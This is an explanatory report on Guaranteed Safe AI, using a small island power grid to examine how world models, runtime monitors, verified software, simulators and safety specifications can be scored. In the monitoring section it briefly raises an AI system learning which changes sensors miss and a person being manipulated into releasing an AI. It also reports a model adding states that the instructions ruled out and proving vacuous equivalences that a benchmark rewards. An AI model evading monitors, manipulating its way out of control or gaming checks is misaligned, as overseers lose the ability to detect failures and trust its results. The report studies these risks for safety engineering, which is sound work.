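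The objection does hold against anyone who quotes the proof's 0.1% as the island's risk. Designers who think they need a monitor must think the model could be wrong, and the figure they publish should include that possibility. They would also have to publish the estimates of model error and failed rescue in the formula above, which are much harder to defend than the proof.

### Harm that comes before the alarm

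Monitoring works only if there is time to react. On a small island grid, the loss of a large generator might make the frequency fall by half a hertz per second, from 50 to 49.5 hertz in one second. A controller that reads the frequency once a second might then get its first abnormal reading only as the frequency leaves the band. The engineers would need faster readings or a larger safety margin.

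The fallback also depends on the world model, because the verifier uses it to determine which states the baseline controller can recover from. If the model overstates how quickly a cold, nearly empty battery responds, the verifier will classify some states as recoverable when they aren't. The monitor may not detect the error until the fallback needs power and the battery responds too slowly. A staged test of the cold battery would reveal the error beforehand, which makes the test more useful than the monitor in this case.

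Some harm can't be undone. If a virus enters cells by a route that Ammann's protein check leaves out, the first sign that the model is wrong may be a sick patient. If someone has been manipulated into releasing an AI system, switching to a fallback won't change that person's mind. In such domains the check has to happen before the action, and runtime data can improve only the next model. A capable AI system might also learn which changes the sensors miss, and then a low violation rate would be poor evidence of safety.

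### Where verified software has failed

Software engineers have worked for decades with proofs that depend on assumptions, and some have looked for the false ones. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, injected network and disk faults, and looked for bugs known from other systems.

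They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network and is supposed to behave as the proof assumes. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking. Bug reports for four unverified systems over one year included 12 protocol bugs.

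In GS AI terms, the eleven shim-layer bugs are closest to errors in the world model. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which was already known to lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make an old update overwrite a newer one. Verdi's developers assumed that one system call would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Verdi could also lose data if a server crashed after deleting the old copy of its state but before it finished writing the new one.

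The two specification bugs were different because the running systems behaved correctly. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable the protection against duplicates, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the required property differently. One of the tool bugs was more alarming because IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood, if the prover crashed. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) reports that fuzzing uncovered a series of issues in another verification tool, VerCors.

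Both sides of the debate can use these results. The proofs apparently eliminated the kind of bug they were meant to, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in interface code, typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for that code, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But the study covered only three systems, all prototypes. It also excluded the operating system and hardware, so its bug counts can't show how often assumptions about those fail.

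Later work on cryptographic software found a similar pattern, with an important exception. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers twice found bugs in the specifications they were proving the code against. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, for example when they ran it on types of computer the developers hadn't tested. Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen.

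Kobeissi's preprint *Verification Theatre* (2026) disputes this. It describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code. One of these four was a wrong description of how a multiplication instruction behaves, which undermined the proofs that relied on it. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, later put the total at 16 across six projects.

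A description of a processor instruction is a small world model. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists such descriptions among the assumptions behind its proofs, and says the developers transcribed them carefully from the manufacturers' documents. Anyone can check a description against those documents, or test it by running the instruction on a real chip millions of times. Kobeissi compared libcrux with verified code from Amazon and found the same types of failure, but large differences in how well the two projects documented what their proofs covered.

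The island's engineers could likewise list every assumption in the world model, note which ones they have tested and under what conditions, and plant faults to check that their tests would detect a false assumption. The list would be longer and less certain than for a cryptographic library, because there is no documentation of how the weather or the people who turn on the heaters will behave.

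## Whether fidelity scores track safety

A list of tested assumptions helps engineers find weak points, but a funder choosing between two world models would still like a score for each. Some of the scores researchers have already built compare a model with an expert-written one, others compare generated video with real footage, and a few compare the decisions that a model leads to. People disagree about whether a better score means a safer system.

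### Formal models written by language models

GS AI needs formal models, and experts can't write a new one by hand for every situation. Language models might be able to write them from a plain description. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five language models do this, and cites GS AI among the approaches that rely on formal models.

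Each language model had to turn a description into a partially observable stochastic game. Such a game specifies the players, the possible states, each player's possible actions, the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, and what each player observes. It resembles the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues define, but it uses a single probability distribution, while their definition allows a set of distributions.

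The benchmark has 44 scenarios. Ten are toy environments that test the scoring software. Nine are simple games with known rules, and the researchers wrote a reference model for each by hand. Eleven are "situational" scenarios, which involve issues such as scarce resources or disputed authority. In the other fourteen, local customs may matter. In one of these, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate men and women.

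The researchers analysed 410 first attempts: 135 for the games, 135 for the situational scenarios and 140 for the cultural ones. They applied three kinds of check:

- The mechanical check tests whether the model runs and is consistent. For example, its probabilities must add up to 1.
- The structural check compares the model's states, actions and transitions with a reference.
- The semantic check looks for things that the model should include and for assumptions that it should avoid.

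In the games, 134 of the 135 models passed the mechanical check, and all 135 passed the semantic check. Only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean structural score was 0.366 out of 1, and the median was 0.178.

### How the structural score works

Two modellers may use different names for the same thing, so the scoring software first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models. It then follows both models for three steps from the starting state. The match score m depends on which states can follow each action, with what probability, and on which states end the game. The software also scores each model against itself, which gives r for the reference and g for the generated model. From these it calculates

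coverage = m/r and precision = m/g.

Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2m/(r + g).

If r is 10, g is 40 and m is 8, then coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32. The results for the nine games, with three attempts at each, are below.

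| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Coverage was higher than precision for every language model, so they added extra structure more than they left out required structure. Among the 107 models they wrote that didn't match the reference exactly, 99 had the wrong number of end states, 55 had extra states and 52 had extra transitions. Claude Opus 5 added the most. In one bidding game, the reference has two bid levels and the instructions ruled out inventing others, but one of the models Claude wrote had four bid levels and 101 states. It scored 0.04.

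The researchers had switched off the language models' reasoning for these requests, so the table may understate what the same language models can do.

### What extra and missing structure do to a safety calculation

Djaffal and colleagues argue that these differences matter because software calculates safety quantities from the model, without access to the original situation. These quantities include reachability, which is whether the system can get to a given state and with what probability, and reversibility, which is whether it can get back. The researchers didn't measure how much the differences changed either quantity or any plan.

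The effect depends on what kind of structure is extra or missing. Suppose the island's reference model says that an interconnector trips in one window in 100, and that the frequency leaves the band after one trip in five. The chance of leaving the band is then 0.2%, which is twice what the islanders allow. Consider three generated models, with invented match scores:

- One omits the transition from a trip to "outside the band", so every trip ends in recovery. With r = 10, g = 9 and m = 9, its F1 is 0.95. The verifier calculates a risk of zero.
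- Another divides the battery's charge into dozens of levels but keeps all the probabilities right. With r = 10, g = 40 and m = 8, its F1 is 0.32. The verifier calculates the correct 0.2%.
- A third invents an emergency supply from a neighbouring island, which the controller can call on and which never fails. With r = 10, g = 11 and m = 10, its F1 is 0.95. For a controller that relies on this supply, the verifier calculates a risk of zero.

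Of these models, the safest to rely on has by far the lowest score. A sound overapproximation deliberately includes extra structure. Extra weather or equipment behaviors make a proof harder without making it false, but a proof can be false if the model gives the controller extra options or leaves out dangers. F1 weights additions and omissions equally, so a funder interested in soundness should look first at coverage and then at what is missing.

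Djaffal and colleagues plan to compare models by bisimulation instead of following them for a fixed number of steps. That should stop the score from depending on how finely a modeller divides the states. But bisimulation requires the model and the reference to match each other's behaviour, so it would still count harmless extra possibilities in the model as errors. The one-way relation in the definition of a sound abstraction fits GS AI better, because it requires only that the model allow whatever the reference allows.

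### How far to trust the 0.366

The toy environments give reason for caution, because the scorer gave low marks to three models that the researchers who designed it considered correct. The researchers wrote ten models by hand, which a good scorer should rate close to 1. Seven scored at least 0.96, but the other three scored 0.68, 0.75 and 0.78. The researchers say that these three branch more finely than their references and lose nothing. That only partly explains the scores, because extra branches should mainly lower precision, but precision was about 0.9 and coverage was between 0.53 and 0.69.

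They also ran a second scorer on the same 135 game models. It compares collections of features without matching the two structures the way the first scorer does. With the second scorer, the average F1 rose from 0.37 to about 0.72, and Qwen moved from third place to first. A funder who set a pass mark of 0.6 would fail all five language models with the first scorer but only Claude with the second.

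Results also varied between identical requests, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Of the 45 combinations of language model and game, only four matched the reference in all three attempts. Scores depended more on the game than on the language model, with mean F1 ranging from 0.10 to 0.63 across games. Djaffal and colleagues think that when five language models all depart from the same reference, the game probably has several reasonable formal descriptions. If so, a low score may mean only that the language model produced a different reasonable description from the one the researchers wrote.

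The three-step limit is a more serious problem for safety because the island's specification covers 10,000 steps. If a blackout requires four events in a row, a model that leaves out the blackout can still match the reference exactly within that limit.

### When no single reference exists

The situational scenarios are closer to the situations where GS AI would be used outside a laboratory. Of 135 models, 104 passed the mechanical check. Every model from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, as did about six in ten from the other systems. These scenarios have no unique reference, so the researchers compared each model with a set of features drawn from their own criteria. The resulting F1 scores averaged 0.43 and aren't comparable with the main scores for the games.

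Most of the language models now left out expected structure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest F1 in the games, had the lowest here, at 0.32, because it covered only 21% of the expected features. Claude Opus 5 went from the lowest F1 to the highest, at 0.49, and covered 72% of the features. Its tendency to add detail lowered its score in the games but may have helped when the description omitted a lot. A funder who chose a language model by its game score would have chosen the one most likely to leave out expected features.

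The models also differed in ways the mechanical check does not cover. In a comparison of one valid model per scenario, ten of Claude's eleven models included chance events, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If a model has no chance events and everyone's actions are fixed, the probability of an accident can only be 0 or 1.

For the cultural scenarios, each language model received one description that named the country and one that didn't. Naming the country changed the average semantic score by less than 0.02 for every language model, but Qwen's structural score fell by 0.14. In a follow-up with different place labels, a personnel robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When the label referred to India, Llama wrote a model with eight states, in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When it referred to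 Native Americans in the United States, Llama wrote a chain of sixteen states. A verifier calculating how easily the robot can punish someone would get different answers because of the label.

Djaffal and colleagues don't claim that this is bias. They generated only one model per language model, scenario and condition, and Qwen's game results had varied more between identical requests than any other language model's, so some of its fall may be noise. To establish bias, they propose to show people pairs of models with the place names removed and ask whether the scenario justifies each difference. They have not yet done this, nor have they run their human review of what each model should include. The 135 passes on the semantic check therefore show only that the models satisfied tests that the researchers wrote and automated themselves.

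### A ladder for video simulators

The other main group of scores concerns simulators that generate video. Developers of self-driving cars have started to test driving policies inside these simulators, which learn from recorded footage how a scene might continue. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that such a simulator must be validated before anyone treats its results as evidence. In conventional testing, engineers judge an untested policy using a simulator they trust, which they have built from known physics and compared with measurements. With a learned simulator, they have to question the simulator as well as the policy.

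One proposal adapts existing standards for safety-critical simulation into a scale with five levels. A simulator can qualify for a level only after it has satisfied all the levels below.

| Rung | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks plausible and stays coherent over time. |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands to the car produce correspondingly different videos. |
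| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match the real world within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator detects and refuses inputs from outside them. |
| L3, failure-attributable | When something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving policy failed. |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, results in the simulator correlate with results on the road. |

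A good result in the simulator counts as safety evidence only at L4. Dalrymple and colleagues' levels for world models rank kinds of model assuming they work, whereas this ladder requires evidence that a particular model works. The order of the rungs is a proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether it is right or whether the five rungs together are sufficient.

They separate L1 from L0 because simulators are trained mostly on footage of human drivers, who rarely do strange things. The footage shows what usually follows the actions people take. A new driving policy may take other actions, and the simulator then has to extrapolate. The island's cold-battery problem is similar, in that the new controller enters states the old one avoided.

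### Two driving simulators whose ranking reversed

Oefinger and colleagues tested the lower rungs on two open simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips of real driving from the nuScenes dataset, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. Each simulator received a clip and a commanded path and generated a video of what would follow.

The L0 measures compare the generated videos with real ones. The standard measure, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), uses a neural network to extract features from each clip, then measures how far apart the real and generated clips are as groups. A variant called CD-FVD uses features that respond more to motion. A third measure compares the car's paths in the two groups.

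For L1, the researchers used a separate neural network to estimate from each generated video which manoeuvre the car had carried out and where it had gone, then compared these estimates with the command. For the measurable part of L2, they found the longest time for which the car stayed, on average, within 1.8 metres (half the width of an American traffic lane) of the commanded path.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
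|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| CD-FVD (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Distance between real and generated paths as groups (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time within 1.8 m of the commanded path, on average | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

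Vista scored better than Epona on both measures of visual quality but worse on every measure of following commands. Someone who chose between them by visual quality would have picked the simulator that responded worse to the driving policy.

The estimating network is fairly reliable. On real clips, its estimate of the car's path was off by 0.77 metres on average, well below the 2.2-metre gap between the two simulators. The researchers' software also reproduced another group's published score for Vista.

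The reversal is weaker than it sounds, because Vista's lead on FVD was only about 5% and one of the three L0 measures already favoured Epona. The two simulators differ in design, training data and size, so nobody can say what caused the result. The researchers also scored videos that another group had released for Vista, but generated Epona's themselves. A comparison of two simulators can show that visual quality and command-following sometimes diverge, but not how often. Still, one clear case is enough evidence against approving a simulator on visual quality alone.

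Epona's lead also doesn't make it a good safety test, because nearly three-quarters of its videos ended more than 3 metres from the commanded endpoint. A simulator passes L1 if it carries out the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance (one time in eight), so Vista passes even though it carries out the wrong manoeuvre two times in three.

A simulator can also follow commands correctly and still be wrong about the world. If a policy commands a sharp turn on ice, a real car will slide. A simulator in which the car turns perfectly would get a perfect score for following the command, and the policy would look safer than it is. Checking reactions against real physics is part of L2, and the experiment didn't include that check.

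Even L4 is weaker than a GS AI guarantee requires, because simulator results can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three controllers fail in 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03% of windows in a simulator, but in 1%, 2% and 3% in reality. The correlation is perfect, so anyone using the simulator to pick the best of the three will choose correctly. But all three satisfy a limit of 0.1% in the simulator and break it in reality. The islanders need the simulated failure rates to be right, or at least not too low.

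### Objective mismatch

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where software learns a model and plans with it, encountered this problem before video simulators existed. They train the model to predict the next observation but use it to choose actions. They found that a model's one-step predictive score need not correlate with how well the resulting controller performs, and called this objective mismatch. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who evaluate video simulators have encountered the same problem without using the tools from that earlier work.

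Suppose, for example, that the island's controller can follow one of three plans for the evening. For each plan, two models predict how low the frequency would fall if an interconnector tripped. The frequency must not fall below 49.5 hertz.

| Plan | Profit | Real lowest frequency | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the battery charged | £0 | 49.80 | 49.80 | 49.68 |
| Sell half the charge | £400 | 49.70 | 49.70 | 49.58 |
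| Sell nearly all the charge | £900 | 49.45 | 49.52 | 49.33 |

Model X has an average error of 0.02 hertz, and model Y's is 0.12 hertz. The controller picks the most profitable plan that its model allows. With model X, it sells nearly all the charge, and a trip takes the frequency out of the band. With model Y, it sells half, which is safe. Model X is exactly right about two plans but slightly too optimistic about the one that is both profitable and dangerous.

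Model X's largest error, 0.07 hertz, is also smaller than model Y's, so a worst-case score would have ranked them the same way. But engineers can also use that score to set the verifier's margin. If they know that model X is never off by more than 0.07 hertz, they can require it to predict at least 49.57 hertz, and the controller then sells half the charge, as it should. With a margin of 0.12 hertz, model Y would allow only the plan that earns nothing. Lower error is therefore valuable when it comes with a bound that the verifier uses. Objective mismatch becomes dangerous if a funder mistakes a low average error for such a bound.

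### Scoring the decision

In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose to judge a model by the decisions that depend on it. They call an error "decision-critical" if it changes something that matters for safety, such as whether a plan is acceptable, which plan is safest or which action the planner selects. Let G(M) be the list of such judgements that follow from model M, for a given situation and a given set of plans. For a reference model M and another model M′, the test is

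DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M) ≠ G(M′), and 0 otherwise.

If G records only which plans are acceptable on the island, model Y scores 0 despite its large errors, and model X scores 1. The survey uses the term decision-conditional fidelity for the wider research problem of working out when a model error changes which actions are feasible or how they rank.

The survey also recommends a way to measure this. Testers take a fixed set of plans, evaluate each one in the model, and evaluate the same plans in an independent simulator or a controlled physical test. They then count "false-safe" judgements, in which the model accepts a plan that the reference rejects, separately from "false-unsafe" ones. They can also calculate selection regret,

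U(τ*) − U(τ̂),

where U is a plan's value according to the reference, τ* is the best acceptable plan and τ̂ is the plan chosen with the model. If an excursion costs the islanders £10,000, model X's choice is worth £900 − £10,000 = −£9,100 when an interconnector trips. The best acceptable plan is worth £400, so the regret is £9,500. Model Y's regret is zero.

For GS AI, the false-safe count is more useful than the false-unsafe count, because a false-safe judgement reveals unsoundness, while a false-unsafe one reveals only a lack of tightness. The survey recommends the procedure but notes that no single version of it is established in the work it covers.

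One weakness is that the result depends on which plans the testers list. If they leave out the plan to sell nearly all the charge, model X gets a perfect score. A more capable controller may find plans that the testers didn't think of.

Yu and colleagues, the authors of the position paper on evaluation, draw on a principle called value equivalence, which makes this dependence precise. Let v(s) be the chance that the frequency later leaves the band if a particular controller takes over in state s. For any state s and action a, the risk is

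Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

summed over every possible next state s′. Two models with the same sums are equivalent for this controller and this specification, however much they differ elsewhere. Confusing 50.01 hertz with 50.02 hardly changes the sum, because v is nearly the same in both states. Confusing a recovery with a blackout changes it a great deal.

Yu and colleagues conclude that fidelity is well defined only for a declared set of policies and outcomes. GS AI partly meets this condition because the specification states which outcomes count, but the controllers are harder to declare. Each additional controller adds sums that must agree, so fewer models qualify, and a model meant for every possible controller again needs a worst-case score.

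### Which findings carry over to GS AI

The driving experiment concerns simulators that generate video, and the survey covers learned models in general. The formal models that GS AI needs have no visual quality to measure. Anyone can check whether a formal model responds to actions by reading its transitions, and its builders can state its limits alongside its equations. Inspection could therefore show that a formal model of the island meets the requirements of L1 and part of L2. But showing that its reactions match the real grid would be as hard as for a video simulator.

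Objective mismatch can in principle affect hand-audited formal models too, since the island example used two short lists of numbers and no neural network. But the measurements of how badly predictive scores fail come from learned models, and nobody has made similar measurements for formal ones. Of these studies, only Djaffal and colleagues' is about formal models, and it compares them with other models instead of with the world.

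Judged by the five tests for a crisp metric, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | Defined in advance | Repeatable | Comparable across models | Hard to game | Tied to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely |
| Structural F1 | Yes, given a reference | Yes, with the same scorer | Partly | No | Weakly |
| Visual quality (FVD) | Yes | Yes, with the same sample size | Video only | Partly | No |
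| Following commands | Yes | Yes, with the same estimator | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Correlation with real results (L4) | Yes | Slow and costly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for ranking |
| False-safe count | Yes, given plans and a reference | Yes | Yes | If the plans stay secret | Yes, for the listed plans |

The mechanical check is the most clear-cut of these measures but the least informative, because a model in which nothing ever goes wrong can pass it. Structural F1 is easy to game once the references are public, and a team that keeps them secret still has to persuade others that the references are correct. The false-safe count comes closest to passing all five tests. It also lets a funder compare a set of equations with a neural network, since both can be used to accept or reject the same set of plans.

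None of these scores has been shown to be linked to accidents. According to the survey, none of the evaluation resources it examined measures all of the following under one definition of a hazard: a model's internal accuracy, its ranking of alternative actions, the resulting physical harm, timely intervention and the rollback of faulty updates. The island's engineers could collect some of this evidence by writing 200 plans for the battery, having each world model accept or reject them, and then running as many as they safely can on the real battery, with a conventional plant on standby. But they most want to test the plans that might cause a blackout, and for those they would have to rely on another simulator.

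## Whether a safety specification can be scored

An engineer can test a world model by comparing it with the grid. If something happens that the model ruled out, the model is wrong. A specification can't be tested this way because it makes no predictions. The islanders' rule that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz is a good one if it separates the outcomes they would accept from those they wouldn't. The only way to find out is to ask them, or somebody who decides on their behalf. But the islanders have never thought about most of the possible outcomes, and they may disagree about the rest.

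The safe direction of error is also reversed for specifications. A world model that allows too much makes proofs harder but keeps them true, whereas a specification that allows too much lets a dangerous controller pass. Caution therefore means widening the model but tightening the specification, possibly until no useful controller can meet it.

### Levels 0 to 7

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specifications as they rank world models, by how much safety each would grant if successfully implemented:

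- Level 0: There is no specification.
- Level 1: A pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety.
- Level 2: People write the specification in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: People write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
- Level 4: The top level is written in logic, but neural networks that nobody can interpret link some human concepts to physical states.
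- Level 5: AI systems write a specification made of many parts, and people audit all of them.
- Level 6: People write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive properties, which takes substantial effort.
- Level 7: The specification encodes everything that humans might want, in every context.

The levels rank kinds of specification by ambition and method, so they can't show whether a particular specification is right. Suppose an engineer on the island writes that the average frequency over the 10,000 seconds must lie between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, when she meant that the frequency must never leave that band. Both rules are at Level 3. She could move the specification towards Level 6 by adding voltage, battery reserves and everything else the islanders care about, and it would still contain the mistake.

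Level 1 ranks low because human judgement gives no formal guarantee. But human judgements are the closest thing to an answer key for the higher levels, and most of the measures below use them in some form.

### Vacuity checking

The easiest test is whether a specification rules anything out. For example, "If an interconnector trips, the battery must respond within a fifth of a second" holds for every controller if the world model contains no trips. To check for this, engineers use the verifier to search for a modelled run that breaks the specification, one that satisfies it and, for each "if", one in which the condition occurs. If any of these searches finds nothing, the engineers have to work out why.

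The average-frequency rule passes, because a grid stuck at 49 hertz would break it. Vacuity checking finds empty specifications but not mistaken ones.

Emptiness can be hard to see when a specification has two parts. Specifications for programs usually consist of a precondition P, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which states what the output must be like. A program C is correct if, for every input x,

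P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x)).

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output in a test set and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle, so the specification placed no constraint on the program's output for those inputs. An equivalent for the island would be "provided that nobody turns on a heater, the frequency never leaves the band". Nair and colleagues built this example deliberately, and their experiments don't show how often language models make the same mistake.

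### Mutation testing

Programmers check how good a set of tests is by planting bugs and counting how many make a test fail. Mutation testing applies this idea to specifications. The tester breaks a working system in many small ways and counts how many of the broken versions, called mutants, the specification rejects. When researchers disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests and found that the system still passed verification, they were in effect testing its specification with one mutant.

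Suppose the islanders make five broken versions of a controller that normally holds the frequency near 50 hertz. Each one misbehaves in every window.

| Fault | Effect within 10,000 seconds | Average frequency | Average rule | "Never leave the band" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a generator trip | 49.0 Hz for one minute | 49.994 Hz | Accepts | Rejects |
| Charges when it should discharge, and the reverse | Half the time at 49 Hz, half at 51 Hz | 50.000 Hz | Accepts | Rejects |
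| Responds late | 49.3 Hz for five seconds, ten times | 49.997 Hz | Accepts | Rejects |
| Uses a miscalibrated sensor | 49.4 Hz throughout | 49.400 Hz | Rejects | Rejects |
| Runs the battery flat | 48.8 Hz for the second half | 49.400 Hz | Rejects | Rejects |

The average rule scores 40% and the intended rule scores 100%. A drop to 48 hertz would have to last almost 42 minutes to pull the average out of the band, and a rise later in the window could offset the drop.

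The score depends heavily on the choice of mutants. If the mutants included only the last two faults, the average rule would also score 100%. A specification that rejects every controller, including the good one, would score 100% too. Even the intended rule would wrongly accept a mutant that lets voltages drift.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used mutants to check the specifications in a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems. A language model wrote five plausible but flawed variants of each program, and the researchers kept those that passed some but not all of the ordinary tests. This removed variants that passed every test, which no specification should reject. A standard tool also made small changes to the code. Where these produced too few wrong outputs, the researchers altered correct outputs directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs for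 the specification to reject.

Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but the mutants exposed 60 that were too weak. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it isn't there. Its specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. The researchers could run this check automatically on about 85% of the postconditions and had to review the others by hand.

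### Labelled cases

Mutation testing counts only what a specification wrongly accepts. Testers also need acceptable cases to count what it wrongly rejects. Xie and colleagues call a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if no incorrect program does. Completeness is more important for safety, because an incomplete specification accepts something dangerous.

Nair and colleagues estimate the two properties from a set T⁺ of cases that the specification should accept and a set T⁻ that it should reject:

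R⁺ = (cases in T⁺ that it accepts) / |T⁺|

R⁻ = (cases in T⁻ that it rejects) / |T⁻|

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A specification that accepts everything scores 50%.

On the island, a panel could label 200 logs of 10,000 seconds each, half acceptable and half not. Suppose the panel follows the British practice of excusing brief excursions, and eight of the acceptable logs contain one. Of the unacceptable logs, 90 leave the band but have an average inside it, and seven have an average outside it. The other three never leave the band at all, but the panel rejected them because the battery ended up empty. Neither rule catches those three. The scores are then:

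| Rule | R⁺ | R⁻ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within the band | 100% | 7% | 53.5% |
| Never leave the band | 92% | 97% | 94.5% |

Accuracy would be a misleading score here because a funder who relied on it could choose the flawed average rule. If one log in a hundred were unacceptable, as might happen in ordinary operation, the average rule would judge 99.07% of logs correctly and the intended rule 92.05%.

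The islanders can do all this before anyone trains a controller, because both properties can be checked before an implementation exists, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out for software. *Spec-Harness* (2026) recommends scoring each property separately for the precondition and the postcondition, so that it is clear what repair each defect needs.

### Equivalence to a hidden reference

A finite set of test cases may miss an error in a specification, so CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, requires a proof. An AI system reads a description of each task and writes a specification in Lean without seeing the human-written reference. It must then prove that the two specifications are equivalent.

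In the original evaluation, the best system managed this for 3 of the 161 tasks. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested more recent AI agents on the same tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67 (42%) over several runs. But the agents also compared their specifications with the descriptions. From these comparisons and their own inspection of Claude's reasoning, the researchers judged that Claude had written at least one valid specification for 159 tasks.

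Most of the difference came from the reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In the triangle-area task, which Nair and colleagues also examined, a misplaced condition makes the reference constrain the result only when the base is zero. It therefore accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

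Another 13 tasks had sound references that no generated specification matched, because the description allowed more than one defensible reading. The researchers asked Claude for every admissible reading of each task it had not yet matched. It wrote 290 candidates for 105 tasks, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference. The readings differed most often over which inputs count as valid. Someone writing the island's specification would face similar choices, such as whether the limits apply during planned maintenance. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks from real Python and Java projects, likewise reports that completeness is hard to evaluate because there is no single canonical specification.

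CLEVER's test can also reward nonsense. It asks for a proof that

for every program f: (for all x, P(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x, Q(f, x)),

where P and Q are now the two whole specifications. If no program can satisfy either, both sides are always false and the equivalence is true, even when P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Requiring at least one program that satisfies each specification would close the gap.

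Some researchers instead score how closely a specification's text or structure resembles the reference. This is easier to compute but much less informative. In Nair and colleagues' study, one specification for integer square roots scored 0.435 out of 1 for structural similarity, although a prover showed it was equivalent to the reference.

### Agreement between authors

If there is no trusted reference specification, several people can independently write specifications from the same description. A solver then looks for a case that one specification accepts and another rejects. Given the average rule and the intended rule, it might return a log in which the frequency drops to 49 hertz for a minute. The islanders can say whether they would accept that without reading any logic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to generate such cases.

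Agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose two authors' specifications each reject 10% of a set of logs. They would agree on 82% of the logs even if they rejected them at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they agree on 91% of the logs, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Sosso and colleagues used κ to measure how consistently each agent judged the same references under two prompts, and got 0.73 for Claude, 0.81 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Kimi K2.5.

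Independent authors can still make the same mistake. In a few CLEVER tasks, an agent's specification was equivalent to a flawed reference because it contained the same bug. Three engineers trained at the same utility might all leave out voltage. High agreement therefore shows mainly that the description is clear enough for people with similar backgrounds to read it the same way. If the specifications disagree, it is worth asking what the islanders meant before going further.

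### The rate at which reviewers find counterexamples

A funder could also pay reviewers to spend a fixed number of hours looking for dangerous outcomes that a specification accepts or harmless ones that it rejects. The score would be the number of confirmed counterexamples per hour. A falling rate could mean that few errors are left or that the reviewers have run out of ideas.

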